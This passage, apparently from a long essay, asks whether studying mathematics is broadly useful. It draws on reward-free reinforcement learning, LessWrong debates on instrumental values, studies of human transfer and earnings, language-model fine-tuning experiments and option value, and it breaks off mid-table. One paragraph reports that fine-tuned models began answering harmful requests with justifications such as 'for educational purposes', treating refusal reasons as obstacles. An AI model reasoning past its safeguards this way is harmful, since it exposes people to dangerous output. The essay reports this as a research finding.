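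A program needs far fewer episodes to prepare for a limited number of goals than for all possible goals. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang and colleagues report that if the program will face only N reward functions, the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of N and the extra factor of S disappears. Going from a thousand possible goals to a million only doubles the logarithmic factor, from about 7 to about 14. Most of the episodes in Jin and colleagues' result are needed to prepare for every possible reward function.

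Some of the extra experience needed to learn without a known goal may also come from treating the world as a list of unrelated states, where learning about one square of a maze gives no information about the next. In a linear Markov decision process, each state and action has a known list of features, and both the rewards and the chances of moving between states are weighted sums of those features. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) claims that, in these environments, learning without knowing the reward in advance is no harder than learning with it.

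When it finishes exploring, the program of Jin and colleagues has something closer to a map than a skill. It can predict where its actions lead, but it must still work out how to reach a goal once it is given one. This is a reason to learn how the world works when one's goal is unknown, but not obviously a reason to choose mathematics over, say, spending a year in several different jobs.

### Skills learned without a reward

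A program can also learn skills before it has a reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses methods for doing this. Each skill is a policy, or way of behaving. The methods maximise the mutual information between skills and states, which means they look for policies that lead to such different states that someone who saw only the state could make a good guess at the skill.

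Eysenbach and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's share multiplied by its reward. If each policy's shares are plotted as a single point, the points for all the policies the program could follow fill a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, a policy at one of the corners is best, and every corner is best for some reward. A program that had learned a policy for each corner could therefore do as well as possible on any such reward by picking the right policy.

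The methods do not generally find every corner. Suppose a robot moves between three rooms and can follow any of three policies, or a mixture of them.

| Policy | Workshop | Library | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly workshop | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly library | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Roaming | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The methods keep only the policies that are furthest from the average of those they keep. Here they keep the workshop and library policies, which on average spend 45% of the time in the workshop, 45% in the library and 10% in the kitchen. They drop roaming because it is closer to that average. If the robot then gets a reward of 10 for being in the kitchen and nothing for the other rooms, each of its two skills earns 1 on average, while roaming would have earned 3. Learning more skills would not help, because the robot would only copy the ones it had. Eysenbach and colleagues prove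 that this can happen however many skills the program is allowed.

Another result favours these methods. A program can start from the average behaviour of its skills and then adapt to a new reward. Its loss is the amount by which it still falls short of the best policy after adapting, plus how far it had to move from its starting point. No other starting point has a lower worst-case loss across possible rewards. The proof assumes that the program can adapt perfectly in one step, and it leaves out how the program would collect the data or change its policy. Because the result concerns the worst case, it shows that the skills are a robust preparation, but not that they help much on average across likely rewards.

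In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a program has to act well on a new reward function without further practice or adaptation. It can attempt this by storing the share of time that each learned policy spends in each state. When a reward function arrives, the program multiplies each share by that state's reward, adds up the results for each policy, and follows the policy with the highest total. The robot could do this with its two skills, but it would still earn only 1 in the kitchen because it has no roaming policy. It would do no better if the reward depended on something it had never recorded, such as whether the lights were on. The builder of such a system still has to guess which features of the world will matter to its users.

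### Subjects that only look general

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, thinks people often misjudge which subjects are general. His main example is pure mathematics. He says one can apply abstract algebra or topology to many problems, but the resulting insights are usually either irrelevant to the problem or easy to notice some other way. By the measure above, the best result without the subject is almost as good as the best result with it. He acknowledges some exceptions.

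Wentworth is concerned with solving problems that nobody basically understands, such as fusion power or cancer. Specialists would already have solved these problems if their knowledge were sufficient, so he expects an outsider's advantage to come from skills learned elsewhere. For problems like building bridges or treating infections, specialised methods usually work, and it makes sense to learn them.

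Most of the technical subjects he recommends are still mathematical:

- probability and information theory
- programming and algorithms
- dynamical systems and control theory
- optimisation and microeconomics
- linear algebra and numerical analysis

He considers some other subjects general within a smaller area, such as mechanics and electrodynamics for rough estimates in the physical sciences. His view is therefore consistent with advising a student to learn mathematics, but which mathematics she learns matters a great deal.

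To find other general skills, Wentworth suggests keeping a list of 10 or 20 problems that one does not know how to solve, and learning techniques that seem to help with several of them. His own list has included ageing, factoring large numbers, building a flying broomstick and genetically engineering a dragon. This method estimates generality from a sample of goals, so the result depends on the sample. Almost all the problems on his list are technical, so linear algebra was likely to seem useful. Someone whose list included ending a civil war and bringing up twins would probably learn different skills.

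Wentworth gives an example from a card game called Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player must find a group of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. For instance, a red-and-blue card, a blue-and-green card and a red-and-green card make a valid group. One can solve the game in general by writing each card as a column of ones and zeros, with a row for each colour, and looking for columns that add up to an even number in every row. Row reduction, a standard procedure from linear algebra, will find them if one tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. This version is the sort of thing students would meet in an abstract algebra course, but Wentworth says anyone who understands ordinary row reduction can work it out.

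The hard part is noticing that the game is a linear algebra problem. Courses mostly give students practice in doing row reduction, and much less in recognising where it applies. The measure of generality uses the best result someone could get with a skill, so it is an upper limit on what a student gains. A student who never recognises an occasion to use linear algebra will not reach that limit. Wentworth recommends exercises in recognition, such as taking a theorem and looking for something quite unfamiliar to apply it to.

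One reader pointed out that a person can always study any of these subjects more deeply instead of starting the next one, and that Wentworth had not explained when to stop. Wentworth answered that one should learn enough to recognise reliably when a technique applies, and leave the rest until it is needed, provided there will be time to learn it then. Another reader thought he had neglected the skill of finding and formulating good problems, and he agreed that it was worth highlighting.

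Wentworth relies mainly on his own experience. He warns that he has never made much use of formal exercises, and that he designed his suggestions to imitate what he ended up doing while working on hard problems. He does not compare people who have studied these subjects with people who have not, a comparison needed to tell how much studying mathematics helps with other work.

### Valuing the means for their own sake

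If some means help with almost every goal, an agent with no goal yet might consider adopting those means as its goals. A blogger known as Roko proposed something like this in 2008. He argued that people should value for their own sake the things that a large majority of agents would pursue as means, such as creativity. He called these things "universal instrumental values" and thought that starting from them gave him a more objective morality than starting from what humans happen to like.

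Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied in "Invisible Frameworks" on the blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that no action is useful to every possible mind, since a mind could exist whose only goal is not to do it. Roko could still count what most minds would do, but he would first have to decide how much weight to give each kind of mind. The measure of generality has the same difficulty with weighting goals.

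Yudkowsky mainly objected that Roko was ignoring what the means are for. Driving is useful because it gets people to dinner parties or to shops that sell chocolate. Almost any agent will find travel useful, so Roko's view implies that people should value it for its own sake and might as well drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had overlooked such cases because he had thought only of means that humans already find appealing, like creativity.

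He also accused Roko of counting the same value twice. Suppose the student can drive to a party worth 10 to her or walk to one worth 12. She should walk. But if she gives driving an extra value of 5 because it is useful for getting to parties, driving scores 15 against 12 for walking, and she goes to the worse party. She would make the same mistake if she worked out how much mathematics might help with her possible goals and then added extra value because mathematics is useful.

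Yudkowsky accepted that the question of how many agents would do something has an objective answer, once the weights and what counts as doing it are specified. But so does the question of how much health there is in a certain place. He compared Roko to an imaginary species that cares only about whether heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Its members could prove that 91 is 7 times 13, and would regard this as a decisive reason against heaps of 91. The proof is objective, but it gives no reason to anyone who doesn't already care about primes. Similarly, most minds would not care that most minds find something useful. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later discussion page for the essay, people who consider changing their morals always use the standards they already have.

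Carl, one of Roko's correspondents, raised a different problem. Two agents with opposite aims would each want power for themselves but not for the other, so they would disagree about whether it was good for agents in general to be powerful. Roko replied that he had meant to consider each agent in isolation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that destroying everyone with different goals also seems useful for most goals, though another answered that this usually takes too many resources to be worth attempting.

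In Roko's defence, one commenter observed that many things people now want for their own sake, such as food and social status, began as means. Natural selection gave people these desires because having them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Schmidtz's scholar, who cultivates a love of writing to get a university job, is a smaller example. A student who takes up mathematics because it is useful may also come to love it, but her reason to pursue it would then no longer depend on its being useful for other things.

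After thinking about it for a long time, Roko accepted that Yudkowsky's criticism was largely correct. He agreed that finding universal values compelling is itself a preference, which someone else can reject.

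## Evidence on whether mathematics carries over to other work

The argument's third premise is that mathematics is one of the skills that help with most goals. It could help as a tool, a prerequisite or training. A shopkeeper uses it as a tool when she calculates her profit margin. It is a prerequisite for a student who needs a mathematics grade to get into an engineering degree, or calculus to follow the lectures. It serves as training when having studied geometry helps someone spot a gap in a legal argument that contains no mathematics.

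Tools and prerequisites only help with goals that involve mathematics at some stage. Training could help with almost anything, but only if there is transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. In the earlier example, the mathematics course was worth 8 to the student as an engineer and 4 as a translator. Translators seldom calculate and rarely need a mathematics grade, so most of those 4 points would have to come from training. If the two careers are equally likely, mathematics must be worth more than 2 to her as a translator to beat the drawing and language courses.

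### Reasoning in people

The belief that mathematics trains the mind is at least as old as Plato. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, call it the Theory of Formal Discipline. They note that people still use it to argue for giving mathematics priority in schools, despite a lack of strong research evidence for it.

*Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* compares people with different amounts of mathematical training, from students on introductory courses to academics. But the advanced students had already chosen harder mathematics at school, and the gap in mathematical knowledge between them and the others had widened since. If the advanced students reason better, mathematics may have trained them, or they may have chosen it because they already reasoned well. A comparison made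 at a single time cannot separate these explanations, and the study leaves the effect on specific reasoning skills for further research.

In a 1924 study, the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested several thousand American high-school pupils twice, a year apart, and compared the gains of those who had taken different subjects. The choice of subjects made little difference, but pupils who started out ahead gained more whatever they studied. Thorndike concluded that some subjects seem to produce good thinkers mainly because good thinkers take them.

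Attridge and Inglis also followed students over time, but tested only their reasoning about conditional statements, such as "if a parcel weighs more than 2 kg, it goes by van". They compared students who had chosen to continue with mathematics after it stopped being compulsory with students who had chosen English literature. The mathematics students' reasoning changed more, even though nobody had explicitly taught them conditional logic.

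However, the mathematics students moved towards what psychologists call a defective understanding of the conditional, rather than towards the answers a logic textbook would give. Someone with this understanding treats the rule "if a parcel weighs more than 2 kg, it goes by van" as irrelevant to light parcels. They avoid the mistake of concluding that a parcel sent by van must weigh more than 2 kg, when the van may carry light parcels too. But they may also miss the valid conclusion that a parcel sent by bicycle weighs 2 kg or less.

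This is the most direct evidence here that mathematics works as training for people, and it is fairly modest. The students chose their own subjects, so those who chose mathematics might have developed this way anyway. Conditional statements are also common in mathematical proofs, so the skill did not have to carry over far. A study of this kind cannot show whether mathematics would help someone judge a witness or plan a project. The literature students may have improved at something the tests did not measure.

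Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet used a series of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, to test whether people who practised chess, music or working-memory exercises got better at unrelated tasks. The average benefits were small, and they shrank towards zero when the comparison group was given another activity. These results make it less likely that any one subject improves thinking in general. They may not apply to mathematics, however, because people study it for years and most of the training programmes were much shorter.

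### Earnings

Economists have asked whether people who take more mathematics earn more because of it. They face the same selection problem, since able and ambitious students are more likely to take advanced mathematics and would probably earn more than other students even without it. Economists therefore look for cases where something unrelated to students' ability or ambition changed how much mathematics they took.

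*Is there a Causal Effect of High School Math on Labor Market Outcomes?* (Joensen and Nielsen, 2009) uses a pilot scheme in Danish high schools that let students combine advanced mathematics with other courses more flexibly. As a result, some students who would otherwise have avoided advanced mathematics took it.

An invented example shows how such a scheme can separate the effect of mathematics from that of ability. Suppose 1,000 students attend schools with the scheme and 1,000 similar students attend schools without it. Advanced mathematics is taken by 300 students in the first group and 200 in the second. Years later, the first group earns €200 a year more per student, or €200,000 in total. If the scheme affected earnings only by getting 100 more students to take mathematics, those students gained €2,000 a year each on average. The comparison is between whole groups, so it doesn't matter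 that the students who took mathematics were abler than their classmates.

Joensen and Nielsen found clear evidence that mathematics raised the earnings of students who took it because of the scheme. Part of the effect came from these students going further in higher education, as one would expect if mathematics is a prerequisite. The result may not hold for students who would take mathematics, or refuse it, under any rules. Mathematics also may not explain the whole effect, because the scheme changed which subjects students could combine with it, and the new combinations may have been useful in themselves.

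Goodman (2019), in *The Labor of Division*, studied US states that raised the minimum amount of mathematics students needed to finish high school. Because states did this at different times, he could compare students who left school before and after a change with students in states that had not yet made one. The new requirements led Black students to complete substantially more mathematics courses, and their later earnings rose. For a student who took an extra course because of the rules, that course raised earnings by 10%, about half as much as a whole year of high school.

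White students' coursework and earnings did not change. If the states that raised their requirements had happened to have growing economies, white students' earnings would probably have risen too. This comparison doesn't rule out some other change that helped only Black students at the same time.

The estimated effect also depends on the data and method. In a draft of the same paper, Goodman (2009) estimated that each additional year of mathematics raised Black students' earnings by 5–9%. He estimated the requirements' effect on coursework from one sample and their effect on earnings from another, then combined the two.

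Goodman's result mostly concerns ordinary school mathematics. Chicago Policy Review's *How Does Compulsory Math Education Close the Racial Income Gap?* points out that rules about class time seem to do little to get students into more challenging courses. The Danish scheme is more relevant to an already competent student considering a year of advanced mathematics.

### What a wage gain shows

If studying mathematics reliably raises students' incomes, that is some evidence that it is broadly useful, because money helps with most goals. But the gain may differ greatly between careers, and an average would not show this.

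Suppose 100 students take an extra mathematics course. It allows ten of them to become engineers at €44,000 a year instead of shopkeepers at €24,000, and makes no difference to the other ninety. Average earnings rise by €2,000 a year, but the course is useful only to students who might want to be engineers. Goodman's result could partly reflect a similar pattern, because some of the gain in earnings came from students moving into occupations that require more cognitive skill. A student who would not want those occupations might gain less.

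Wages also measure what employers will pay for, which may have little to do with the student's goal. If she wants to raise children well or write poetry, mathematics might help a great deal or not at all, and her salary would be the same. Even in paid work, an employer may value a mathematics grade as a sign of ability, without expecting the applicant to use any mathematics. This explanation is less convincing for a course that everyone has to take, since passing it does less to distinguish applicants.

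The earnings studies also don't clearly separate the three kinds of usefulness. Someone in a more skilled job might use mathematics every day, have needed it to get the job, or think more clearly because of it. Joensen and Nielsen's finding about higher education suggests that at least part of the gain came from mathematics being a prerequisite. Neither study isolates an effect on thinking in general.

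### An experiment with a language model

Researchers can take two identical copies of a language model, train one only on mathematics and test both on other tasks, which they cannot do with students. Because the copies start out identical, selection cannot explain a difference in their scores. The career benefits of studying mathematics, such as getting into a better university, cannot explain it either.

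Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with about 14 billion adjustable numbers, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, after the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct.

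They then tested each version on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks, and on tasks that need little reasoning. The other reasoning tasks included programming, graduate-level science, medical questions and planning. The last group included following instructions and answering questions about a passage. The table gives the average percentage scores.

| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
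|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning also raised the average score, while supervised fine-tuning more than halved it. For other reasoning tasks, the paper reports 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model, but the model's four scores average 51.0.

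One planning test accounts for much of the apparent transfer to other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7 on it, and the trained models scored 68.6 and 65.4. But the same original model scored 54.3 on planning in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), so the low starting score may reflect how the model gave its answers more than how well it could plan. Without the planning test, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with supervised fine-tuning.

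Huan and colleagues also looked at how training changed the models' choice of words. In one example, they asked for a resignation email. The model trained by imitation had become more likely to use words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit long attempts at hard problems. Its word preferences had shifted at 158 points in the response, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning model. The researchers think this leads to needless deliberation, which makes the model worse at simple tasks.

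They found a similar contrast among models that other developers had already trained. For each model, they calculated the gain on each test as a fraction of the original score, averaged these fractions over a group of tests, and divided by the average for mathematics. They multiplied the result by 100 and called it the transferability index. A model with an index of 50 improved half as much on those tests as it did in mathematics, relative to its original scores.

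In the main comparison, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning. Eight of the nine had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, so some benefit from mathematics carried over even in these models. Four of the five reinforcement-learning models had a positive index for both groups of tasks.

The index can mislead, however, when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. Huan and colleagues also trained a version of their model on solutions without long deliberation. It improved only slightly at mathematics, but its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, which pushed its index for other reasoning to 741.5.

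### Later experiments on imitation

Huan and colleagues' experiment suggests that imitation transfers badly, but they trained that model for only one and a half passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the experiment with a similar set of about 20,000 problems. After one pass, they too saw large gains in mathematics, small gains on some other reasoning tests and losses on instruction-following. When they continued training to eight passes, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and finally rose above where they had started. By the end, the 14-billion-parameter model's scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction-following.

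Repetition was part of the reason. With the same batch size and number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on the science test after eight passes through 2,500 problems, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. A larger set still helped when the model trained on every problem eight times.

Ren and colleagues' most interesting result for premise 3 comes from a game called Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The game needs only basic arithmetic but a lot of trial and error. They trained the model on long solutions in which the solver tried combinations, checked them and went back when they failed. Its score on a test of school competition problems rose from 77.8% to 91.5%, and its programming and science scores also rose. Training on solutions to varied mathematics problems, with the trial and error removed, helped less with all three.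 Methods such as checking and backtracking seem to have carried over more than any knowledge of mathematics.

If mathematics helps with other work because it teaches certain habits, another subject that teaches them might help as much. Ren and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics solutions and another on programming solutions. On a difficult mathematics test, the original model scored 14.7%, the programming copy 60.3% and the mathematics copy 66.0%, so training on programming gave almost nine tenths of the improvement that training on mathematics gave. On a programming test, the programming copy scored 66.9% and the mathematics copy 55.1%, and training on mathematics gave only about six tenths of the improvement that training on programming gave. The comparison is rough because the two sets of solutions came from different sources, but it gives no reason to prefer mathematics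 to programming as general training.

The transfer also depended on the learner. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics. It kept producing long answers, apparently without learning how to use them. Training on Countdown barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family that started out weaker at reasoning. People may need to know a fair amount already before general problem-solving habits help them much.

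Training on long solutions also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Phrases that justified answering, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of the trained model's responses, compared with 6.3% of the original's. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its reasons to refuse as another obstacle.

### Later experiments on reinforcement learning

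Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the other half of the original experiment. They used almost the same mathematics problems to train two models with reinforcement learning, the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. The table shows some of the models' percentage scores outside mathematics.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
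|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved in science and planning but got worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma got worse in science and planning, better at using tools, and slightly worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues had reported that Qwen improved slightly at following instructions after the same kind of training, so their finding that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities looks less secure. Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than short supervised fine-tuning, which cut Qwen's score for following instructions to 22.0% and Gemma's to 23.9%.

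Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating each answer as the result of choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Under idealised assumptions, training on mathematics keeps the strategies that mathematics rewards, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Suppose a model facing a new kind of task would try algebra 50% of the time, systematic search 30% of the time and recalling a fact 20% of the time. If mathematics rewards algebra and search, the model uses algebra 62.5% of the time and search 37.5% after training. It gets better at tasks that need search and loses the ability to do those that need recall.

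Some of their observations fit this explanation. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers. The original model might have used those strategies in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that training taught it anything new.

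Two smaller results fall between the optimistic and pessimistic ones. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics maintained or slightly improved general reasoning and programming scores in models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning does less harm than supervised fine-tuning but brings only limited gains outside mathematics.

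*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) is more negative. It reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa. Some of these models had not been trained on ordinary text before mathematics, which may have left them with little to apply it to. Ren and colleagues got much better transfer with models already trained on a wide range of text.

### Transfer into mathematics and out of it

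It is easy to confuse evidence that other subjects help with mathematics with evidence that mathematics helps with other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, made it possible to look at both. They trained copies of two models, with 7 and 32 billion adjustable numbers, on 3,000 examples from each of six domains:

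- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic puzzles
- predicting what a piece of code does without running it
- answering questions about tables

Mathematics, programming and science scores improved readily after training in other domains, while the other three domains mostly needed training of their own. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because the models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning brought out existing abilities. On this view, the practice did more to improve the models' use of old skills than to give them a new general one.

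Training in mathematics may carry over little to an unfamiliar task. It seems like it should help with zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. A 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues had trained on all six domains scored 39.4% on these puzzles. Two models of the same size that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6%.

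Harder mathematics did not reliably transfer better to other work either. Removing easier problems from the training set raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%. But its score on a fairly easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, though it did slightly better on one harder test involving tables.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) describes mathematical reasoning as "highly transferable", based on an experiment in which training a 4-billion-parameter model in each of four domains improved its mathematics score. That shows transfer into mathematics. Training in other domains, including mathematics, barely changed the model's scores on logic and puzzles. This agrees with Cheng, Hao and colleagues, and it is not encouraging for someone who hopes to learn mathematics first and apply it to everything else.

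Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains usually matched or beat training only on the domain being tested. Their mixture contained six times as many examples as each single-domain set, so the comparison doesn't show whether mixing would do as well with the same total number of examples. Even so, a company that doesn't know what its users will want has good reason to train on many kinds of task instead of relying on mathematics to carry over to them.

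### How well each kind of usefulness is supported

The case for mathematics as a tool is strong but limited to certain goals. It rests less on these studies than on ordinary examples, such as nurses working out doses and shopkeepers setting prices. These examples are convincing for arithmetic, percentages and some statistics, which people with very different goals can use. They are less convincing for more advanced subjects, where Wentworth's doubts about pure mathematics apply.

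Joensen and Nielsen found that mathematics raised earnings partly by leading students into higher education, which is good evidence that it is useful as a prerequisite. Graham had this kind of usefulness in mind when he advised students to stay upwind. It lasts only as long as the relevant courses and employers keep requiring mathematics, and it doesn't help someone whose goal doesn't require it.

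The evidence that learning mathematics improves other work is weaker for people than for language models. Attridge and Inglis found a change in one kind of reasoning that is close to mathematics, and Thorndike found little sign that the choice of subject mattered. The results from language models are mixed. Training on mathematics can improve a model's programming and science when the model is capable enough and the training suits it, though some of the science questions may simply require mathematics. Training on programming can similarly improve a model's mathematics, but neither seems to help much with unfamiliar puzzles.

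Premise 3 is therefore fairly safe to assume for a student whose possible careers are mostly technical or commercial. It is doubtful for the student choosing between engineering and translating, because mathematics would have to be worth more than 2 points to her as a translator, and the studies of people give no good reason to expect that.

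## Where the value of keeping options open comes from

The argument's fourth premise is that the goal will become clear in time for the agent to use its skill. A wider choice of careers may do little for the student if she still cannot tell which one she wants when she has to choose. The usual advice leaves out this problem because keeping options open sounds worthwhile whatever happens next. Economists have studied it for people who choose between sets of options and for people who put off irreversible decisions.

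### Choosing a menu before the meal

Suppose the student has to book a restaurant today for dinner tomorrow. One restaurant serves only fish, one serves only steak, and one serves both. If she knew she would want steak, the restaurant that serves both would be no better for her than the steakhouse. If she prefers it to each of the others, she is presumably unsure which dish she will want.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this guess into a theorem. He considered a person who ranks menus now and will later choose one item from the menu she gets. The items can be anything, including careers. With a finite number of possible items, his conditions on her ranking are these:

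- She can compare any two menus, and if she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- She likes every menu at least as much as a shorter one made from the same items. This is what Kreps means by a preference for flexibility.
- If adding some items to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a longer menu that includes the original one makes it no better either.

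For example, suppose she would like the steakhouse no better if it also served soup. This suggests that she would never need soup when she could have steak, so soup should add nothing to a menu of steak and fish either.

Kreps proved that a person who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. It is always possible to write down a list of tastes she might have, with a value for each item under each taste, so that her ranking follows from this formula:

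value of a menu = the sum, over all tastes, of (probability of the taste × value of the best item on the menu for that taste)

The table gives some possible values for the student's dinner.

| Dish | If she feels like fish | If she feels like steak |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 2 |
| Steak | 4 | 8 |

If the two moods are equally likely, the fish restaurant and the steakhouse are each worth 6. The restaurant with both is worth 9, because she gets 10 in one mood and 8 in the other. But the formula assumes that she will know her mood when she orders. If she had to order today, without knowing it, the restaurant with both would be worth only 6, so the extra 3 comes entirely from finding out what she wants before she chooses.

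The theorem describes people who rank menus in a certain way but does not show that they are right to. Someone might always book the restaurant with both dishes and then order steak every time. Her bookings would fit Kreps's conditions, but she would be wrong about her own tastes.

The student only needs to rank menus for the theorem to apply, even if she cannot name her possible tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, note that Kreps later reinterpreted his analysis as a model of contingencies that a person does not foresee. The model therefore suits the year-10 pupil who had "no idea" what she wanted to do.

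However, different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by considering a richer set of choices. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, such as a dieter who would rather not see the cakes. Even then, someone who sees only the student's bookings cannot separate how likely a mood is from how much it matters. If the fish mood were half as likely but mattered twice as much, it would contribute the same amount to the value of every menu. This is another form of the difficulty of comparing a point of success in engineering with a point in translating. To separate likelihood from importance, an observer would also need to see what she orders and how often.

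A preference for flexibility does not by itself favour mathematics over technical drawing. In the example, the restaurant with both dishes offers everything the steakhouse does at no extra cost. But mathematics does not give a student everything drawing would, since drawing was worth 10 to an engineer and mathematics only 8. She therefore has to weigh the flexibility she gains against what she would lose if she became an engineer.

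### News that arrives before a decision

Environmental economists faced a similar problem when they considered whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions made under uncertainty. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains, say, a plant that would make a valuable medicine. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, but if it clears the forest now, it cannot get it back.

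A simple cost-benefit calculation compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever. This leaves out the possibility of keeping the forest for now, finding out what it contains, and then deciding. Economists call the value of finding out, for someone who has kept the choice open, quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = (value of waiting when news is coming) − (value of waiting when no news is coming)

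Keeping options open can benefit even a government that is indifferent to risk and cares only about expected value, because it does better if it can act on new information.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives an example of how to use this quantity and how someone might misuse it. An investor can pay 1 for a project that returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. If she invests now, her expected profit is 1. She can also wait a year, but she values a profit next year at 90% of the same profit now. If she learns nothing in the meantime, the best she can do is invest anyway, which is worth 0.9. If she learns what the project will return, she invests only if it will return 4. Waiting then gives her a 50% chance of a profit of 3, which is worth 1.35 after the 10% reduction for the delay.

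The quasi-option value is 1.35 − 0.9, or 0.45. But waiting improves her position by only 0.35, because she could have had 1 by investing at once. This net gain is what writers on finance usually mean by the value of a real option to postpone.

If she instead counts next year's profit at only 60%, waiting for the news is worth 0.9 and she should invest now. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, so a positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the whole decision. Here the news would be worth 0.3 to someone who had already decided to wait, but nothing to this investor, because she should invest before it arrives.

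Hanemann adds that some conclusions change if a landowner can develop part of the land instead of all or none. Studying is more like the partial case, since a student can usually divide a year between mathematics and something else.

Keeping her options open has quasi-option value for the student only if she will learn more about her goal before she makes a later choice, she can change that choice in response, and committing now would be hard to undo. If she is never going to find out what she wants, waiting will not help her decide. If she discovers that she wants to be a nurse only after enrolment for the nursing course has closed, she cannot act on what she has learned. And if she could move from drawing to nursing without losing any time, she would not need to keep her options open in advance. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the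 same point about decisions in general.

The chapter also warns that delay can have irreversible effects. Governments that wait for better science before cutting emissions avoid spending money they could not recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be permanent. Similarly, a year spent studying mathematics can keep other careers open but rule out ballet.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value usually is. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the implied cost of giving up a year's chance to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average for cleaner water. The survey was small and about water, so it gives no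 guide to the value of a student's options. Still, the two results suggest that quasi-option value varies too much in size to assume that it will decide a choice.

### The two-period example

An invented example can show how much of the case for mathematics depends on premise 4, though other numbers would give other results. The student has two periods in which to learn. She is equally likely to want to be an engineer, a nurse, a shopkeeper or a translator. Her goal is fixed from the start, whether or not she ever finds out what it is, and success in each career counts equally.

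Each career has its own skill. In each period, the student can study either mathematics or one of these skills. Mathematics helps only if she studies it first, because the later course builds on it. The right skill is the one for the career that is her actual goal.

| What she learns | Worth |
|---|---|
| The right skill for two periods | 100 |
| The right skill for one period, without mathematics first | 50 |
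| Mathematics, then the right skill | 80 |
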